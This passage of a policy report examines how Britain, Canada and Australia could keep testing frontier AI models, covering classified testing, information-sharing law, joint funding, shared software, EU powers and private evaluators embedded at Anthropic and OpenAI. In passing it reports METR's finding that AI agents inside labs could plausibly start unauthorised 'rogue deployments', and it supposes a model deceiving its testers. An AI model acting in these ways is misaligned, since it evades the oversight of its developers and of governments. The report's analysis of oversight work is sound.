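Chemical and biological testing looks most vulnerable, because the institute runs tests in both fields itself and Biden's plan for classified versions was less advanced. The Energy Department says it coordinates assessments of these threats across the government, so it might take over the testing, but it would need access to the models. NNSA got access directly from Anthropic, whereas other agencies may have relied on the institute's memorandums.

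The agencies could also lose track of one another's findings. A Biden memorandum had required every agency that tested AI models for safety to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text of the new memorandum contains neither this rule nor the nuclear testing task, though both might appear in its classified annex, which was due by early September. TRAINS could continue if someone appointed another chair.

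For now, the US institute still works with the security agencies. In October 2026 it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on what developers should do when an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This is evidence that three TRAINS members cooperate, but not that they run classified tests together.

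### What do the allies' own agencies know?

The table lists the main public bodies that are likely to hold the relevant secrets. It does not show that they test AI models.

| Risk | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | NNSA and its laboratories | Atomic Weapons Establishment | No weapons programme | No weapons programme |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Defence, energy and homeland security departments | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Defence Research and Development Canada | Defence Science and Technology Group |
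| Cyberattacks | NSA | GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre | Communications Security Establishment | Australian Signals Directorate |

Britain has had nuclear weapons since 1952, so its specialists could write and mark nuclear questions from their own knowledge. It has also researched defence against chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down for decades. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the defence laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI. The cyber centre's help with Zero Energy is a documented example of a British security agency taking part in a test.

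Canada and Australia could draw on their defence scientists for chemical and biological tests. They could use their signals agencies for cyber tests, and Australia's agency already partners with its institute. Both countries also have civil nuclear scientists who could recognise some dangerous answers, but neither country has its own nuclear weapons programme to check those answers against.

Defence laboratories and signals agencies publish little about their work on weapons or attacks, and their governments would have the same reasons as the US government to hide the results of any AI model tests. So neither an agency's ordinary work nor its silence shows whether it tests AI models.

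### What may the Americans share?

The US Atomic Energy Act lets the president share nuclear weapon designs only with an ally that has already made substantial progress on such weapons. Congress made this exception in 1958 with Britain in mind, and the two countries signed their Mutual Defence Agreement that July. The agreement lets them exchange classified information on weapon design and on what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons. In 2024 they removed the need to renew parts of it every ten years.

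Based on its terms, the agreement probably allows American and British nuclear experts to compare test questions or judge a model's answers together, though much of what the two countries exchange under it is secret. It covers the governments' information, not a company's property, so British testers would still need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to run a model on a classified British network.

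Britain can't pass American weapon designs on to Canada or Australia without US consent, because the law requires a recipient to keep restricted data within its own jurisdiction. Neither country is entitled to weapon designs. Both have narrower agreements for defence planning, and Australia can also receive information about naval reactors for its planned submarines.

The Five Eyes arrangements are broader but do not override the law on restricted data. They grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the US to share signals intelligence, with exceptions that either side could request. The NSA's growing role in cyber testing could help the allies because, unlike the Commerce Department, the NSA has worked closely with their signals agencies for decades. But the NSA can mark a result for Americans only. An allied agency that does receive a result needs permission to pass it to its country's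 AI institute, whose staff would need clearances.

In October 2026 Canada and Britain agreed to exchange sensitive reports on advanced AI through these channels, but that agreement does not commit the United States to anything. The US institute had its own memorandum with the UK institute in March 2026. NIST's slides group it with agreements for sharing evaluation results confidentially, but confidential results are not necessarily classified.

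Trump's June memorandum also directs the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings with allies, but those findings concern threats from foreign AI. They might help Britain understand a Chinese model. For American models, the allies would get at most some test methods under the memorandum. The NSA and the intelligence director were to submit these methods by early October for publication "where appropriate".

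## How could the allies close the gaps, and who else could help?

The three allied governments can share research funding and testing software at little cost, but neither would give them access to unreleased models. A law could secure that access if the developer wants to sell in their country and the US government lets it comply. Private evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with unusually deep access, but they mostly study whether models misbehave, while the US institute would leave the largest gap in cyber, biological and chemical testing.

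### Pooling money

All three institutes support the UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, so it is a useful precedent for shared funding. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The Government of Canada (2025) announced at the time that its institute would contribute C$1 million through CIFAR. Australia's institute, OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, but the UK institute's announcement does not state Australia's share.

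At the exchange rate in the Canadian announcement, C$1 million is about £550,000, or 2% of the fund. OpenAI gave ten times as much, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also funders. Company money is tolerable in a fund for basic research because that research does not evaluate any company's product. If the institutes set up a similar fund for release tests, they would have to exclude the developers and find the money themselves.

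Canada spent its contribution on Canadian projects. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four projects would each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The researchers also get computing and expert support. Governments probably find funding their own researchers easier to accept than paying a foreign agency, and they could fund shared test development in the same way.

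One of the four projects could help testers directly. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying how to estimate failure rates too low to observe in ordinary tests. If a model is given a dangerous request 300 times and refuses every time, the tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still be far too high for a product with millions of users. Better statistical methods would help every institute without requiring more access to models.

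But a grant fund is slow. The Alignment Project took about seven months to make its first awards, choosing 60 projects from more than 800 applications, while a release test may have to finish within a week. A grant fund is also less dependable than a permanent budget. In February the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the UK AI Security Institute said the round would open that summer. By August the institute said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

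Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the UK institute against becoming a research funder, because they want its technical staff to concentrate on work that others can't do. CIFAR already awards research grants, so Canada might be a better home for the next joint fund.

### Sharing software

Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, is a cheaper way to pool work. A test written for it combines tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a method of scoring the answers. Another institute can run the same test on a different model. Sharing tests this way would have prevented some of the trouble the Network's members had with their school mathematics test in 2024.

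Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, already use Inspect. If the US institute closed, its successors would need little extra work to run any of its tests that were written for Inspect, as long as somebody gave them the files. The private tasks would be the most valuable and the hardest to get.

They want Inspect to become the standard tool for public bodies, non-profits, testing firms and developers. New firms could then start up more cheaply and hire people who already know the software. The British government would have to keep paying to maintain it, but this would cost far less than building separate tools in each country.

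If Inspect, the software the institutes share, had a fault that lowered scores, every institute using it would get the same wrong result, and their agreement would make that result look more reliable. The institutes could guard against this by repeating a few important tests in other software.

### Dividing the risks

Canada and Australia together have too little money to cover every risk, so the three institutes could divide the work. For example, Britain could take biology and chemistry, Australia could build cyber ranges with its signals agency, and Canada could work on statistics and tests in several languages. Each team would gain experience faster, and no two countries would pay for the same range.

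The drawback is that each risk would have only one tester. If only one tester had examined o1 in 2024, nobody would have known that its cyber results depended on the choice of tasks. A country that relied on the UK institute alone would have had no replacement during the institute's two-month pause in 2026.

How much a second tester adds depends on how often it misses the same things as the first. If one institute misses a dangerous ability in one case out of five, and a second misses it as often but independently, both will miss it in only one case out of 25. If they use the same tasks and software, they will tend to miss the same things, and the figure will be closer to one in five. Real institutes would fall between these two figures.

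The allies could appoint a lead institute for each risk and have a second institute check a sample of the lead's work with its own test tasks. This would cost more than leaving each risk to one institute, but much less than having every institute test for every risk.

The allies would still have to persuade developers to deal with more governments. Seconding Australian and Canadian specialists to London would avoid some of that difficulty, because they could work on models that the UK institute has already obtained. Developers might object to foreign staff seeing their models, and if Britain lost access, all three countries would lose it. Secondment is still probably the quickest way to add testers, because it needs no new law or laboratory.

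### What could a law require?

A country can set conditions for selling AI models within its borders, as it does for medicines and cars, but it can't easily order an American company to hand over a model that the company has no plans to sell there. Besides requiring developers to allow tests, a law meant to replace voluntary agreements would need to set a date for access, a minimum number of days for testing, and a duty to supply the version without safeguards. It would also need penalties large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

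Australia has gone furthest, but its planned law has not settled most of these points. The British prime minister is seeking an international compact first. Canada's AI minister has promoted an international board, which would need either the developers' consent or laws in its member countries.

The main objection to such a law is that a developer could delay releasing its model in the country or never release it there. Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so a company in a hurry might well release elsewhere first. Delay would do little to protect Australians from cyberattacks, because an attacker in another country could use the model from the first day. Meanwhile, Australian companies could not use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. Australian researchers experienced some of this under the June export controls.

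However, a guaranteed right to test is most valuable when relations are bad. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can withhold the model that worries the tester most, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A legal duty would also subject all developers to the same test, so careful companies would no longer fear losing time to careless ones.

A well-drafted law could reduce the delay. It could require developers to give the national institute access as soon as they give it to any other outside tester, so that the tests run side by side. It could also limit the duty to models well ahead of those already on sale. If the three allies accepted one another's results, developers would face one test instead of three, and the allies would together be a market of well over 100 million people.

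However the allies word their laws, the US government could still block the tests they require. If it forbade a test that Australia required, for example, the developer would have to stay out of Australia, and American officials would have decided which AI products Australians could buy.

Compulsion might also damage voluntary cooperation, such as OpenAI's work with the UK institute on biological safeguards. A company that faces fines may provide only what the law requires. A legal minimum would work best if institutes could still make voluntary agreements that go beyond it and left enforcement to a separate regulator, as Australia plans to do.

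### How do the EU's powers compare?

The EU already has much of what Australia is planning. Its AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check that the developer complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. The office may request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and may appoint independent experts to test it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

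This is a much stronger position than Britain's, but it applies later in a model's life. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the AI Office's clearest right to test begins when customers can already use the model. The Office could still find a dangerous ability and demand changes, but that would be too late for an open-weight model.

The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, applies at an earlier stage. Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These evaluators need not belong to a government, so a developer can meet the commitment by hiring a private firm. The UK institute could offer its services under the code, but developers would not have to choose it.

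The EU also has a market of about 450 million people, which a developer would be far more reluctant to give up than Australia's. The allies could benefit from that leverage without copying the EU's law. The European Commission belongs to the same Network of institutes and has taken part in its cyber tests. If the Commission's AI Office shared its findings, Britain, Canada and Australia would learn something about American models even when their own institutes had no access, though confidentiality rules would limit what the office could share.

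American states are making rules too. MINT Research reports that Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, supported the bill. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its rules, not what its next model can do. But foreign governments could read the public summaries without asking the US government. A federal ban on state AI laws, which some members of Congress want, might stop the audits before they begin.

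### Could other public bodies step in?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. Singapore's may be the most useful partner, since it helped lead all three of the Network's joint tests. Japan and South Korea also contributed to those tests.

Those tests are good evidence of skill but not of access to unreleased models. The Asian institutes would face the same obstacle as the UK institute if the White House told developers to wait. They could contribute most by writing new tasks and checking released models, which would leave the UK institute more time to test models before release.

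Other American agencies have better access through the testing framework in President Trump's June order, which is voluntary for developers (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft called for 90 days with each model instead of a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

The framework could outlast the US institute, but the allies would learn little from it. In a September letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for the framework to be published and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access. If the rules were published, the allies would at least know how long they might have to wait for a model, but they would still need a separate agreement to see any results.

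In February 2025 the US institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, to assess models on its behalf. A developer could have its model tested once and choose to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Using one test for many governments would save developers a lot of time. But the announced subjects were mathematics, reasoning and coding, not weapons, and a developer could keep a bad result private. Scale also sells services to AI companies, so it would have had commercial reasons not to upset them.

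### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether its controls and monitoring work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

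By mid-November both developers had announced their first arrangements.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it may examine | An important restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
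| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased, and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models and the company's own alignment tests | May not publish results on internal-only models |
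| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access to Anthropic is the widest. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what was removed.

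METR also tests models in the more traditional way. Its website lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September, the day the model came out. METR therefore almost certainly had the model before release. Nobody has said publicly whether the UK institute did too. In 2025, the UK institute and Apollo Research both worked on pre-release versions of an Anthropic model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

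Access inside a company can reveal risks that a release test would miss. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents working inside those companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected that to change within months. A government that first sees a model a week before launch would miss such risks during the months when the developer was already using it.

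OpenAI's programme is more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and may read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests. They can ask for more, and Transluce will report what OpenAI refused. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

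Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to more people and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected to the company's power to approve evaluators' staff (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Mowshowitz was more favourable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He agreed that the programme fell short, but he thought the partners credible and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do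 it.

Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord and not Altman's earlier pledge. The accord commits companies to less, so a company can honour it while giving outside evaluators far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

Even with generous access, testing teams need enough people to use it. When two METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

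### Who pays for private testing?

Non-profits mostly rely on their own funds, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to models and the tokens to run them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and equipment.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, is commercial. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each, or two and a half times the UK institute's budget before its latest increase. If they invest that much, private testing could soon be much larger than the allied governments' own testing.

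The money also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it. The Accenture partnership is hard to defend by that standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company.

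Governments could pay private evaluators themselves. The evaluator would then answer to the public body that hired it, and the developer would have to work with only one outside group. But the developer would still have to agree to give that group access. Even with a British government contract, a British firm might lose access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Apollo Research and Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work with Anthropic, as part of Britain's testing industry. An order like June's, which covered all foreign nationals, would shut out their British staff along with the UK institute's.

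### What can a government do that they cannot?

The private evaluators' subjects overlap only partly with the US institute's. All four OpenAI assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers incidents inside companies, whether agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. The US institute's instructions hardly mention these subjects. SecureBio covers biological and chemical weapons, but so far it is only reviewing Anthropic's account of the risks. The company Irregular tests cyber abilities, and Accenture's remit is broad enough to include them.

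A government body can also draw on classified knowledge. A private evaluator may employ people with security clearances, but the government decides what classified information they can see.

Governments can also act on what they learn, as Britain's cyber agency did after Zero Energy. A minister who receives an alarming result can warn hospitals, change the law or call another minister. METR can publish its results, which may embarrass a developer into acting, but it cannot force the developer to delay a launch.

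Transluce's terms show how a serious finding might fail to reach a government in time. Transluce may not publish anything about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings, but OpenAI may ask for redactions in the public version. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, the British, Canadian and Australian governments might not learn of it.

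The allies could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to send the complete reports to the UK institute as well. The institute already handles confidential material from both companies, and the extra work would take a few people's time. Reports can leave out the details that would help an attacker, so they should be easier to share than the models. The developers might still worry about leaks, and the White House might treat the reports as it treated the models in September.
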